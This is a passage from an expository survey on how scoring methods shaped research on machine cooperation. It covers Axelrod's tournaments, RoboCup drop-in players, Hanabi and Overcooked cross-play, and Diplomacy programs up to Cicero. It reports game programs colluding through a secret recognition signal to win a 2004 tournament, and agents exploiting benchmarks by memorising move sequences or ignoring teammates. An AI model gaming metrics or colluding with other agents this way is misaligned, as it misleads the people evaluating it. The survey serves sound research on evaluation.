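Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a single match. It gains on an opponent only by defecting while the opponent cooperates, and it defects only after the opponent has defected. Each gain therefore makes up for an earlier loss, and tit for tat is never more than five points behind. Against a program that always defects, it scores 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 199, and loses 199 to 204.

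Tit for tat can lead on total points even when it loses matches. Suppose two copies of tit for tat and one constant defector all play each other. Each copy of tit for tat gets 600 points against the other and 199 against the defector, for a total of 799. The defector wins both its matches but gets only 408 points, so it would rank first by matches won but last by points.

Rapoport and colleagues re-ranked the real tournament by number of wins. Tit for tat won no matches and fell from first to last. The match scores show that a program called Joss won the most matches, 12, although it came twelfth on points. The runner-up on points beat tit for tat by 600 to 595, exactly the score they would get if both cooperated for 198 rounds and the runner-up then defected in the last two. Counting wins rewards this kind of defection, even though it gains very little.

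The tournament's format mattered too, because it strongly affected which cooperative program won. Rapoport and colleagues tried all 756,756 ways of dividing the 15 programs into three groups, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit for tat won only 11% of these tournaments, and the original runner-up won 30%. Nice programs still won 99.7% of them, because scoring by points kept cooperative programs on top.

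Axelrod's score was convenient, but a program's total also depended on who else had entered. The order of the top eight depended largely on two of the less cooperative programs, because tit for tat scored 597 points against each of them and most of its rivals scored far fewer. When the top eight played only each other, tit for tat tied for last place.

### How entrants responded to the score

Rapoport and colleagues conclude from the program descriptions that most of the first entrants had tried to win individual matches, even though programs were ranked by total points. These entrants were experts on the game, but they did not at first build cooperative programs, although the scoring favoured cooperation.

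Axelrod sent entrants to his second tournament a detailed analysis of the first. This time 63 programs competed, without information about how long each match would last. Tit for tat won again. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and found that the programs cooperated 75% of the time on average. They attribute this partly to entrants who had seen tit for tat do well and designed programs to resemble it or to cooperate with it.

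Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs and a more complicated program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so the original single run could easily have had a different winner. When each move had a 1% chance of being reversed by accident, tit for tat fell below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. In a field of 272 programs with no such errors, Borufsen's was the best of the original entries but came 16th. Most of the programs above it had learned their strategies through automated training. They cooperated strongly with each other and exploited weaker programs.

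### Collusion in the anniversary tournament

Organisers held an anniversary tournament in 2004, with occasional errors in the players' moves. Entrants could each submit several programs, and 223 programs took part. Marginal Revolution's *Is tit-for-tat the best strategy in games?* (2004) quotes a press report about the 60 programs from Southampton University. These began with a known series of five to ten moves to recognise each other. When two of them met, one then sacrificed its own score so that the other could score repeatedly. They defected against all other programs to keep their scores down.

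Southampton's programs took the top three places. Over 200 rounds, a program that always defects against a partner that always cooperates gets 1,000 points instead of the 600 it would get from mutual cooperation, but the pair's total falls from 1,200 to 1,000. The University of Southampton's *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* describes the method as one that lets agents collude instead of competing. This was cooperation, but not the kind that Axelrod's tournaments had made famous. A program's score was a reasonable proxy for its ability to get along with strangers only when each program played for itself.

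Limiting each entrant to one program would not fully prevent collusion, since different entrants could secretly agree on a signal. Slany and Kienreich, who also entered a colluding team, showed that no general procedure can detect every case of hidden collusion. Their other entry, an improved tit for tat that can recover from a run of mutual defection, did not rely on collusion. It came third in the 272-program tournament that Knight and colleagues ran.

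### Distributed AI

Researchers in distributed AI also worked on cooperation in the 1970s and 1980s, but without any shared score. They designed systems in which several programs solved a problem together. One of the best known was the contract net, which Reid Smith published in 1980. A computer with a job to assign announces it to the others on a network. Those that could do the job send bids describing how well suited they are, and the first computer awards the contract to the best bidder. The winner can divide the job and assign the parts in the same way. One of Smith's applications was a network of sensors that mapped traffic.

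In the early 1980s, Victor Lesser and Daniel Corkill built a simulated network of vehicle-tracking sensors to compare ways of coordinating such systems. Their group could test its own methods on it, but the field had no common score, like a chess rating, for comparing methods from different laboratories. The field still grew into research on multi-agent systems, and a standards body adopted a version of the contract net in 2002. The lack of a convenient score may have slowed the field or kept it smaller, but so may the difficulty of the problems or a shortage of money.

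Most of these systems assumed that all participants followed the same rules. *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges* (MacAlpine and Stone, 2017) points out that several later frameworks for teamwork made the same assumption. In SharedPlans, for example, agents tell each other their beliefs and intentions, which helps only if the others can interpret and use the messages.

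### Robot football

RoboCup, the annual robot football contest, held its first competition in 1997, a few months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Its founders, led by the Japanese researcher Hiroaki Kitano, wanted a standard problem to follow chess, on which researchers could test many technologies together. In football, unlike chess, the situation changes constantly, players see only part of it, and each robot has to make its own decisions. The founders' long-term goal was for humanoid robots to beat the human World Cup champions by 2050.

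A football team that passes and shares out positions well should win more often, so RoboCup could use match results to measure cooperation without anyone judging the teamwork itself. This convenient competitive score gave researchers a reason to work on cooperation.

But the score depends on other abilities as well as teamwork, such as walking and kicking. The robots on a team also usually come from the same laboratory, so their programmers can decide in advance which robot goes for the ball. In 2013 RoboCup began to test ad hoc teamwork, in which robots cooperate with unfamiliar partners without agreeing beforehand how to play.

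### Joining a team of strangers

*Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition* (Genter, Laue and Stone, 2016) describes the version with physical robots. All entrants used the same model of small humanoid robot. Organisers put robots from different laboratories together in teams of five and told entrants not to coordinate in advance. Over three years, 30 organisations made 56 entries.

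Each robot needed its own score, but teammates shared the same result. Even a robot that never entered the field got credit if its team won. The organisers could not play enough games for the effects of good and bad teammates to average out, so they added human judges.

| Year | Games | Score from results | Score from judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2013** | 4 | Average goal difference | Three judges rated teamwork from 0 to 10 |
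| **2014** | 15 | Average goal difference | Six judges awarded points for actions such as useful passes, and for participation |
| **2015** | 19 | 2 points for a win, 1 for a draw, 0 for a loss | Four judges used simpler criteria, and their scores had twice the weight |

Genter and colleagues call the scoring scheme the hardest part of designing the competition. Judges were often confused about when to give bonuses and penalties, and they rarely wrote down their reasons, though they had been asked to. In 2014 one robot missed most of its games, and its judges' score was so low that the other 22 robots all scored above 54 after the scores were rescaled from 0 to 100. As a result, the judges influenced the ranking less than the organisers had intended.

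The scores affected how the robots played. In 2014 some entrants avoided playing goalkeeper because they thought it offered fewer chances to earn points from the judges. More robots played in goal in 2015, which Genter and colleagues think was probably due to the new scoring scheme.

Success with familiar teammates only weakly predicted success with strangers. The correlation between rankings in the main and drop-in competitions was 0.30 in 2014 and 0.36 in 2015. The 2015 main champion came ninth in the drop-in competition. In an exhibition match that year, it beat a team of the five best drop-in players 5–0, and several of the five kept going for the ball at once. Genter and colleagues suggest that these robots had been programmed to guard against unreliable teammates and failed to adapt to better ones.

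Simulated robots made it possible to play far more games. In *The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges*, MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues (2014) replayed a seven-game two-dimensional competition over 4,200 games. The program that had originally come last rose to third. The winner of the main competition came last as a drop-in player.

Playing more games reduces the influence of luck, but goal difference can still reward players who ignore their teammates. In a three-dimensional simulation, MacAlpine and colleagues tested a version of their program that only dribbled and never kicked the ball. Its average goal difference was 1.37, compared with 0.78 for the original version. They suggest that their program was more skilful than most of its teammates, so passing was likely to hurt the team.

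### Separating teamwork from skill

MacAlpine and Stone tried to remove individual skill from the score. They first measured how many goals a team made up entirely of program a wins by, on average, against a team made up entirely of program b. They called this relSkill(a, b). With N programs and K players on each team, the goal difference that skill alone would give program a in mixed games is

skill(a) = [sum of relSkill(a, b) over all other programs b] / [K(N − 1)].

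The teamwork score is the program's actual average goal difference in mixed games minus this number.

To check the method, they created ten programs, two at each of five maximum walking speeds. In each pair, one program left the ball to a closer teammate and the other went for it anyway, unless the teammate was an identical program. The fastest programs beat the slower ones by 0.24, 0.78, 1.36 and 1.73 goals. Counting each margin twice, once for each program at that speed, gives a total of 8.22. Dividing by 5 × 9 gives a skill of 0.183.

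| Program | Goal difference in mixed games | Skill | Teamwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full speed, interferes with teammates** | 0.109 | 0.183 | −0.074 |
| **70% speed, does not interfere** | 0.017 | −0.118 | +0.135 |

Goal difference ranks the faster program higher, but the teamwork score correctly favours the slower one. In this test, all five programs that did not interfere scored above all five that did. With a wider range of speeds, however, the method overrated weak players, and MacAlpine and Stone had to correct it by adding reference programs whose teamwork was already known.

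They then applied the corrected method to the ten programs from a 2015 competition. With five reference programs added, there were 378,378 possible line-ups, so they played 1,000 games and predicted the results of the rest. Their own university's program came first for teamwork. The method needs no judges, but it requires far more games than physical robots could reasonably play.

The league later replaced the drop-in competition with a mixed-team tournament, which was in the rules by 2017 (RoboCup, 2017). Two existing teams join forces and make sure beforehand that their robots can communicate, according to AIhub's *#RoboCup2019 Standard Platform League Competition Day 3* (2019). The robots therefore no longer had to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. AIhub does not explain the change. Ease of scoring may have been a reason, since a joint team's results are easier to score than one robot's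 contribution, but entrants also valued the chance to work closely with another laboratory.

### Repeated games with people

In 2017 the computer scientist Jacob Crandall and colleagues returned to repeated games, in which points are easy to count, and added human partners. *Cooperating with Machines* first compared 25 algorithms on the 144 two-player games, using six measures and matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. A generous version of tit for tat did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma but poorly across the whole set. Algorithms that minimise regret, like those behind the best poker programs, also did poorly. The choice of measure affected the rankings. An algorithm called Bully tied for first on average score in the longest matches but came 20th on worst-case score.

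Only one algorithm, S++, did well on every measure. It chooses among a set of strategies, keeping those that could earn at least as much as it currently aims for. After following a strategy for m rounds with an average payoff of R, it updates its target α:

new α = λ^m × α + (1 − λ^m) × R,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ^m is 0.9, the target is 3 and the average payoff is only 1, the new target is 2.8. Repeated disappointment therefore makes the algorithm willing to accept less.

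S++ did not consistently cooperate with people, so the researchers created S#, which can also exchange simple messages such as threats, praise and proposed plans. In three studies, 220 people played 472 games. In the last study, 66 people played three games without knowing whether their partner was human. Allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. With messages, S# cooperated with people about as well as people did with each other.

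Two copies of S# did much better than two people, though a copy of S# is an unusually easy partner. People often broke off successful cooperation, and many did not keep their promises, whereas S# usually did what it had proposed.

This comparison does not seem to have become a standard benchmark, and there is no direct evidence of why. The matches between algorithms were about as convenient as Axelrod's tournaments, but every new algorithm would have needed new volunteers for the human part. The games were easier to reuse, and *TMGBench* later tested language models on the same 144 games.

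## StarCraft, Hanabi and Overcooked: familiar and unfamiliar teammates

Three fully cooperative benchmarks spread quickly after 2018, unlike repeated games with human partners. They are based on battles in the video game StarCraft II, the card game Hanabi, and Overcooked, a video game about working in a shared kitchen. Teammates share a single score, which is easy to record, so the popularity of these benchmarks counts against the claim that easy scoring led researchers to neglect cooperation. But a team's score depends on who the teammates are, and the most convenient teammates are copies of the program being tested or other programs that trained alongside it.

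### Battles with a familiar team

A single program usually controls a whole army in StarCraft II. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, wanted to study teamwork, so they kept only the game's battles and gave each soldier its own controller, or agent. Each agent sees only the area around its soldier. The team has to learn tactics such as shooting at one enemy at a time without wasting shots on one that is about to die. The enemy army follows the game's built-in script, and the team's score is the percentage of battles it wins.

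The benchmark, SMAC, has 14 scenarios. In one, 27 soldiers face 30 of the same type. In another, six soldiers have to block a narrow corridor against 24 attackers. During training, the learning method can use information about the whole battlefield. In the test, each agent has to act only on what it can see, but its teammates are still the ones it trained with.

Samvelyan and colleagues chose cooperative problems partly because they are easier to score. Such problems, they wrote, "avoid difficulties in evaluation inherent with general-sum games". One such difficulty is deciding which opponents to use. General-sum games include mixed-motive games, in which interests partly conflict, so convenience was a reason to study cooperation instead of these games. The researchers also chose cooperation because many real systems, such as traffic networks, have one operator who sets a goal for the whole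 system. And they wanted a common standard, because most earlier papers had used one-off toy problems.

SMAC soon became that standard. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning from 2016 to April 2022. It found that SMAC had quickly become prominent after its release in 2019, and that only one other benchmark, a set of simple games with moving particles, rivalled it in use. Many papers used just one benchmark. *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) added 29 papers from the rest of 2022 and found that SMAC was still the most common benchmark by a sizable margin, and that newer alternatives had mostly failed to become widely used.

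Mathematical tractability does not explain this popularity well. When teammates each see only part of the situation, finding their best joint plan can take exponentially long, as Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) note in *The Hanabi Challenge*. Researchers could not expect to solve such problems in general, but they could easily score attempts at them.

SMAC also had some weaknesses common to popular benchmarks. By 2021, the best programs won nearly every battle on most of the popular maps. Papers often reported results on only a few maps, and Gorsane and colleagues showed that the choice of maps could change how two methods compared. Across all 14 maps in SMAC's original experiments, a training method called QMIX clearly beat an older one called VDN. Across a plausible selection of six, the two performed equally well, and VDN learned faster.

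### Winning without looking

Several of SMAC's designers later helped to find a more basic flaw. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that could see neither enemies nor teammates and knew only their own identification number and how much time had passed. These agents won as often as agents with normal vision on several maps, and the researchers could train a good team this way on all but four.

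This was possible because every battle on a map began with the same soldiers in the same places, and the enemy followed the same script. A team could learn a sequence of moves that worked and repeat it with little change. The blind agents did much worse overall, so sight still helped on many maps. Their memorised moves could also be well coordinated, since the agents had learned them together. But winning this way does not show that the agents can respond to each other.

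Ellis and colleagues' new version, SMACv2, randomly varies the soldiers and their starting positions. In one variant, only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it reliably, so the others have to work out where to attack from that agent's behaviour. Leading training methods struggled with many of the new scenarios. SMACv2 is a better test of whether teammates react to each other, but they still train together. Training together is reasonable for warehouse robots with one owner, and much less so for self-driving cars from rival manufacturers.

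### Left, right and cross-play

The two drivers on a narrow road, who each score 1 if their choices match and 0 if not, show why the choice of partner matters. A program that trains with a copy of itself will settle on one side and then score 1 with that copy every time. Suppose half of all training runs settle on left and half on right. A program that meets a randomly chosen stranger has an even chance of finding one with the same convention, so its average score is

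½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5.

A program that chose at random would also average 0.5, so training has produced a perfect self-play score but no ability to drive with strangers. With ten equally common conventions instead of two, the average would fall to 0.1. This problem does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, because equilibrium strategies are interchangeable.

Cross-play measures what self-play misses. Researchers run the same training procedure N times, starting from different random settings, to get programs π₁ to π_N. If J(πᵢ, πⱼ) is the average score when program i takes the first seat and program j the second, then

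cross-play score = [sum of J(πᵢ, πⱼ) over all i ≠ j] / [N(N − 1)].

The self-play score is the average of J(πᵢ, πᵢ), where each program plays with a copy of itself. If five of ten driving programs keep left and five keep right, each program agrees with four of the other nine, so the cross-play score is 4/9, or about 0.44. It approaches 0.5 as the number of programs grows.

*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reports an experiment in which this happened. It used counterfactual regret minimisation, the method that had worked well in poker, on a tiny version of Hanabi with two good conventions. Across 30 training runs, the method sometimes learned one convention and sometimes the other. Players from runs with different conventions failed to coordinate.

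### Hanabi and its private languages

In Hanabi, two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, one in each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each correctly played card earns a point, so the highest possible score is 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see every hand except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint that identifies all of a teammate's cards of one colour or one number. The team starts with eight hints and can earn more, mainly by discarding. The game ends after three wrongly played cards, and under the published rules the team then scores zero.

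Hanabi players can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify the colour and number of every card they need. So they have to read more into a hint than its literal meaning. If someone points out a single red card, even a beginner will often guess that it is safe to play, since there would be little reason to mention it otherwise.

Programs that train with their own copies can develop much stranger rules. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that tells the partner to play the leftmost card. This works well between copies, but an unfamiliar teammate would think the hint was about blue cards.

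Bard and colleagues, who proposed Hanabi as a benchmark, set researchers two challenges: scoring well in self-play and ad hoc teamwork with unfamiliar partners. They showed that the two were very different. Ten versions of one learning program each scored 20 or more with their own copies in the two-player game, but their scores dropped sharply when they were paired with each other, in some cases to almost zero. The researchers also tried to pair such programs with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules, but it kept crashing because its partners made moves that its rules did not allow for.

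In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) measured the gap more systematically. They tested two additions to a leading learning method, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD). One was their own method, Other-Play, and the other was an existing exercise in which the program also learns to predict whether each of its cards is playable. They trained 12 programs with each combination and ran 10,000 games for every pairing.

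| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| **SAD** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **SAD with Other-Play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **SAD with card prediction** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **SAD with both** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are practically identical, so a researcher who reported only those would have no reason to prefer any of the four methods. In cross-play, the best method scores almost nine times as much as the worst. One pair of SAD programs played badly together because the first used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and the second interpreted it as "play your second card".

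### How Other-Play changes training

Hu and colleagues explain Other-Play with a game about levers. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers, and they get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A program trained by self-play learns to choose one of the nine and scores 1 with a copy of itself. Since nothing distinguishes these nine levers, two separately trained programs will choose the same one only one time in nine and average about 0.11. If both choose the tenth lever, which is unique, they get 0.9 every time. The self-play score therefore ranks these two solutions in the wrong order for play with strangers.

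Other-Play makes a program practise with partners that may have chosen differently between equivalent options. Let φ be a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine levers. Ordinary self-play looks for a pair of strategies that maximises

J(π¹, π²),

while Other-Play maximises the average, over all such relabellings, of

J(π¹, φ(π²)).

For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues relabelled the five colours, which can be done in 5! = 120 ways. In each training game, the two players see the colours shuffled differently, so a "blue" hint from one player might reach the other as "white". A rule that ties "blue" to the first card stops working, and the program has to find hints that make sense whatever the colours are called.

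On the narrow road, left and right are exactly equivalent, so no method, including Other-Play, can do better than 0.5 without outside help such as a traffic law. Other-Play removes only the conventions that relabelling would change. One Hanabi program trained with it used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't change this convention, but a stranger would still misunderstand it.

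*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) trained agents in levels. The first level learns to rely only on what hints literally reveal, without any conventions, and each later level learns to play with the one before. In three-player Hanabi, Other-Play's score fell from 23.98 in self-play to 17.36 in cross-play, while the gap was much smaller at every level of Off-Belief Learning. When paired with a program that imitates human players, Other-Play scored 12.18, and every level of Off-Belief Learning did better.

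### Strangers who are not so strange

Hu and colleagues called cross-play a "cheap proxy" for a program's potential with people. They reasoned that programs unable to work with others trained in the same way would be unlikely to work with people. This is a good reason to treat a low cross-play score as a warning, but a program with a high score may still work poorly with people.

In their own test with people, 20 members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play program and one with a leading self-play program. They averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play program and 9.15 with the self-play program. With the self-play program, 85% of the games ended early because the team had made three mistakes. The same program had scored 20.99 in cross-play with programs that differed from it only in their random starting settings, which would have suggested that it was a fairly good partner.

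In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) added a harder kind of cross-play, in which the partners were built with entirely different methods. They collected a wide range of Hanabi programs and had each play 125 games with each of the others. The table shows three of the programs.

| Program | With its own copy | With separate runs of the same method | With other programs |
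|---|---|---|---|
| **Off-Belief Learning, level 4** | 24.2 | 23.9 | 13.5 |
| **Other-Play with card prediction** | 23.9 | 23.0 | 16.4 |
| **SmartBot** | 23.3 | – | 10.4 |

Off-Belief Learning almost closed the gap between self-play and ordinary cross-play, but it still lost more than ten points when paired with other programs. The last column depends on which programs the researchers happened to include, and one of them chose its moves at random, so no method could have scored close to 25 with all of them. Even so, Other-Play did better than Off-Belief Learning in this column and worse in the one before it. Which method looks best can therefore depend on which kind of unfamiliar teammate researchers use in the test.

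In an intermediate case, two laboratories write their own versions of the same method, and small differences between the versions might lead to different conventions. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) evaluates how well methods for cooperating with strangers withstand such differences. A method that withstands them could still fail with people, who do not train by Other-Play or anything like it.

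### When scores and preferences disagree

In the 2021 paper *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues asked whether people would like the partner with the best cross-play score. Each of 29 volunteers played three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, without knowing which was which. The researchers expected Other-Play to score higher and be more popular because its training, unlike SmartBot's rules, had prepared it to play with strangers.

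They found no significant difference in score, although they could easily have missed a small one with 87 games per program and a different deck every time. The volunteers clearly preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and considered it more reliable. Even the three who had scored 24 out of 25 in a game with Other-Play gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire allowed.

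Experienced players disliked Other-Play the most. They expected a partner to act on their hints, and one complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." SmartBot follows conventions that many human players use, which probably helped. The volunteers' reactions matter even if the scores really were equal, because people may refuse to work with a partner they do not trust. But preference is an imperfect measure of cooperation, since people could prefer a familiar partner to a more useful one.

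The 2025 study repeated the comparison with 241 people and more programs. The score a person and a program achieved together only weakly predicted how much the person liked the program. Some measurements that needed no people were better predictors, including how varied a program's actions were, how often it made obviously good or bad moves, and how well it played with other programs. Siu and colleagues hope to use such measurements to train better partners. The measurements could make scoring more convenient, but a program trained to maximise them may do so in ways people do not like, so researchers would still have to test it with people.

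### Overcooked: conventions or unfamiliar situations?

In Overcooked, two cooks in a small kitchen fetch ingredients, put them in a pot and deliver the finished dishes. They share a score and often have to pass each other in a narrow space. Micah Carroll and colleagues turned the game into a research benchmark in 2019. They used recorded games to build a model that imitated human players, and trained a program to work well with this model. According to the 2021 paper by Siu and colleagues, the Carroll team's experiments showed that programs that did well with other programs could do badly with people, and that learning from human behaviour could help.

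Recording people is inconvenient, so later researchers looked for ways to train good partners without human data. In fictitious co-play, introduced in 2021, researchers train a varied group of partners by self-play, keep copies from different stages of their training, and train a new program to work with all of them, so it has to cope with clumsy partners as well as skilful ones. Siu and colleagues note that this method worked well with people in Overcooked. Hu and colleagues had earlier tried training with a group of partners in Hanabi, but this did not produce good cross-play scores.

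The results may differ because Overcooked was not testing conventions. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found that most failures with new partners in the original game came from unfamiliar situations. If a program and its copy always walk clockwise around the counter, the program will never have met someone coming the other way, and may get stuck when it does. Practising in more situations would fix this, and a varied group of partners provides such practice. The superhuman Go programs that lost to strange attacks may have had a similar weakness.

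Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original Overcooked was not a suitable benchmark for cooperation with strangers, even though it had become one of the most popular. Their new version adds chance events and gives the cooks different information. They showed that practising in every possible situation is no longer enough in this version. Some of its kitchens also require two strangers to work out a way of communicating while they play.

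Work with the new version is still at an early stage in 2026. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) tests an extension of Other-Play in one of its kitchens, where only one cook can see the recipe and the other has to infer it from the ingredients the first one carries. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, vary both the partners and the settings during training. In Overcooked and a foraging game, their method outperformed the alternatives they compared it with when both the partner and the setting were new.

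### What a partner costs

The Hanabi experiments allow a rough comparison of how much testing different evaluations require. Bard and colleagues recommended at least 1,000 games for a self-play score. The other two rows describe Hu and colleagues' cross-play test of one training method and the 2021 study with people.

| Partner | What the test needed | Games |
|---|---|---|
| **Copies of the program** | One trained program | At least 1,000 |
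| **Separately trained programs** | 12 trained programs | 1.32 million |
| **People** | 29 volunteers for a total of about 44 to 73 hours, two ethics approvals and $350 in payments | 174 |

Bard and colleagues' software needs about a tenth of a millisecond per turn, so even a 70-turn game takes about 7 milliseconds, plus the time the programs need to choose their moves. Training takes up most of the computing time in cross-play. One of their programs took about a week to train on a single graphics processor, so 12 such programs would take about 12 weeks of processor time. But researchers should train several programs anyway to check that a result was not luck, and Gorsane and colleagues recommend ten. Researchers with ten trained programs can test 90 cross-play pairings by running the games, with no extra training.

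Money was the smallest obstacle to testing agents with people. Researchers have to find volunteers, explain the game and supervise sessions, and they cannot ask anyone to play thousands of games. Bard and colleagues add that player fatigue is a concern, and that people online often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which distorts the results. Training agents through play with people is even less practical. As *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) points out, self-play can involve millions of games, and researchers can rarely get that many with human partners.

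Researchers generally chose the tests that took less effort. The 2021 study by Siu and colleagues lists published results for 18 Hanabi programs. All 18 have a self-play score, nine have a cross-play score, and only four have a score with people. Siu and colleagues say human tests are uncommon because they take so much time and effort, which directly supports the idea that researchers neglect what is inconvenient to score.

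Habit may explain the missing cross-play scores better than cost does, since self-play had produced the best programs for chess, Go and poker, where a copy of the program makes a good opponent. Siu and colleagues observe that much of the literature on reinforcement learning comes from competitive games. If researchers carried their methods over from these games and kept using copies as partners, work on competition influenced how they studied cooperation, even after they had chosen cooperative tasks.

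Research after 2020 fits the prediction that a score that is easy to compute attracts work. Bard and colleagues had proposed a test of ad hoc teamwork in 2019, but it required a varied pool of partners, and they hoped standard pools would appear later. Hu and colleagues' version needed only repeated runs of the same training program. Several new methods for cooperating with strangers followed within a few years, and papers such as *Off-Belief Learning* reported this kind of cross-play. The score's convenience doesn't fully explain this work, because Hu and colleagues had also supplied a method to improve on, and Bard and colleagues had made the problem widely known.

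Tests with people have also become somewhat easier to run and compare. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops standard questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems, partly from a study in which 94 people played Hanabi with a person and two programs. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tests its Overcooked programs with separately trained partners, a model that imitates people, and real people, who also rate how smoothly the cooperation went. The imitation model and the recordings it was trained on came with the original benchmark. The tests with the model and with people both used kitchens from that version, which Gessler and colleagues had found a year earlier to be unsuitable for testing cooperation with strangers.

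## Diplomacy, Melting Pot and Concordia: scoring partly conflicting interests

The designers of the StarCraft benchmark chose fully cooperative battles partly because mixed-motive games are harder to score. Other researchers have built tests on mixed-motive games, using the board game Diplomacy, simulated worlds with shared resources in Melting Pot, and negotiations between language models in Concordia. These researchers all ranked agents mainly by what each agent, or each group of copies of an agent, won for itself.

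### Three agents in an orchard

A small example shows why no single score is obviously right. Three agents share an orchard of 12 apples for two seasons. In the first season, each takes either 2 apples (restrained) or 4 (greedy). The apples they leave increase by half, and the agents divide these equally in the second season. If only one agent is greedy, the three take 8 apples in the first season. The remaining 4 become 6, and each agent gets 2 more.

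| Number of greedy agents | Each greedy agent gets | Each restrained agent gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | – | 5 | 15 |
| **1** | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| **2** | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| **3** | 4 | – | 12 |

An agent gains one apple by being greedy, and the group loses one, whatever the others do. Suppose a researcher tests agents one at a time, each with two restrained partners. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the greedy agent ranks first if agents are scored on their own return (6 apples to 5), but the restrained agent ranks first if they are scored on the group's total (15 to 14).

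A ranking by fairness can differ from both. When its two partners are greedy, a restrained agent still raises the total from 12 to 13 apples, but the split is 5, 5 and 3 instead of 4, 4 and 4. Someone who cares about equality, or about the worst-off member of the group, would prefer the greedy agent here.

The ranking by individual return also depends on how many copies of an agent play. If copies of the same agent fill all three places, restrained agents get 5 apples each and greedy ones get 4, which reverses the ranking. Axelrod's scoring by total points favoured cooperative programs for a similar reason.

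### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each controlling a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player wins outright by holding 18. Each turn, players first negotiate in private, though no promise is binding, and then reveal their moves simultaneously. A unit can support an attack by another unit, including another player's, so players need allies to make progress.

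If a game ends without an outright winner, one common system scores a player with C supply centres as

score = C² / (sum of the squares of all players' supply centres).

Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score about 66%, 23% and 11%. The scores add up to 100%, so the game as a whole is zero-sum, but any two players can gain together at a third's expense. Unlike most games that require cooperation, Diplomacy has an undisputed score set by its rules.

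In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied the version of Diplomacy without messages, in which a player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders in a turn. Their program, DORA, uses one neural network to propose promising combinations and another to estimate how good the resulting positions are. It looks for an approximate equilibrium among the proposals, tries small changes to them, and trains both networks on the results. It learned entirely by self-play.

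DORA played 26 games against top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It won all 13 as Austria and averaged 78% of the points after a correction for luck. The researchers then trained DORA for the full seven-player game and put a single copy of one program among six copies of another. If the programs were equally good, the single copy would average one seventh of the points, or 14.3%.

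| Single program | Six copies of | Single program's score |
|---|---|---|
| **DORA** | SearchBot, built on human games | 11.0% |
| **SearchBot** | DORA | 1.1% |
| **DORA** | DORA from another training run | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on which run was alone |
| **Self-play that started from human games** | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| **Self-play that started from human games** | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among programs that played like people, but SearchBot did much worse among copies of DORA. These results don't show which program is better. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the pattern to conventions. Two allies have to agree on which unit attacks and which supports, and a support order is useless unless it matches the attack exactly. Separate runs of DORA scored low in cross-play, which suggests that each run had learned its own conventions, as in Hanabi.

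Self-play had worked in six-player poker, where players have little opportunity to cooperate. Diplomacy was just as convenient to score, and a program could just as easily play copies of itself, but self-play no longer reliably prepared it for games with people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), a follow-up, describes DORA as playing poorly with anyone but itself.

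### How Cicero combined planning with conversation

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown et al., 2022) introduced Cicero, a program from Meta that plays the full game and negotiates in English. Before sending a message, Cicero predicts every player's moves from the board and the conversations it has taken part in. It then chooses a move for itself and picks, from the recipient's plausible moves, the one that would help Cicero most. These two moves form an "intent". A language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games writes a message to match the intent, and filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would harm Cicero's prospects. Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its latest plan.

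To avoid DORA's problem, the planning method assumes that players want good results but also tend to behave like people. It models a player as choosing a strategy π that maximises

u(π) − λ × D(π, τ),

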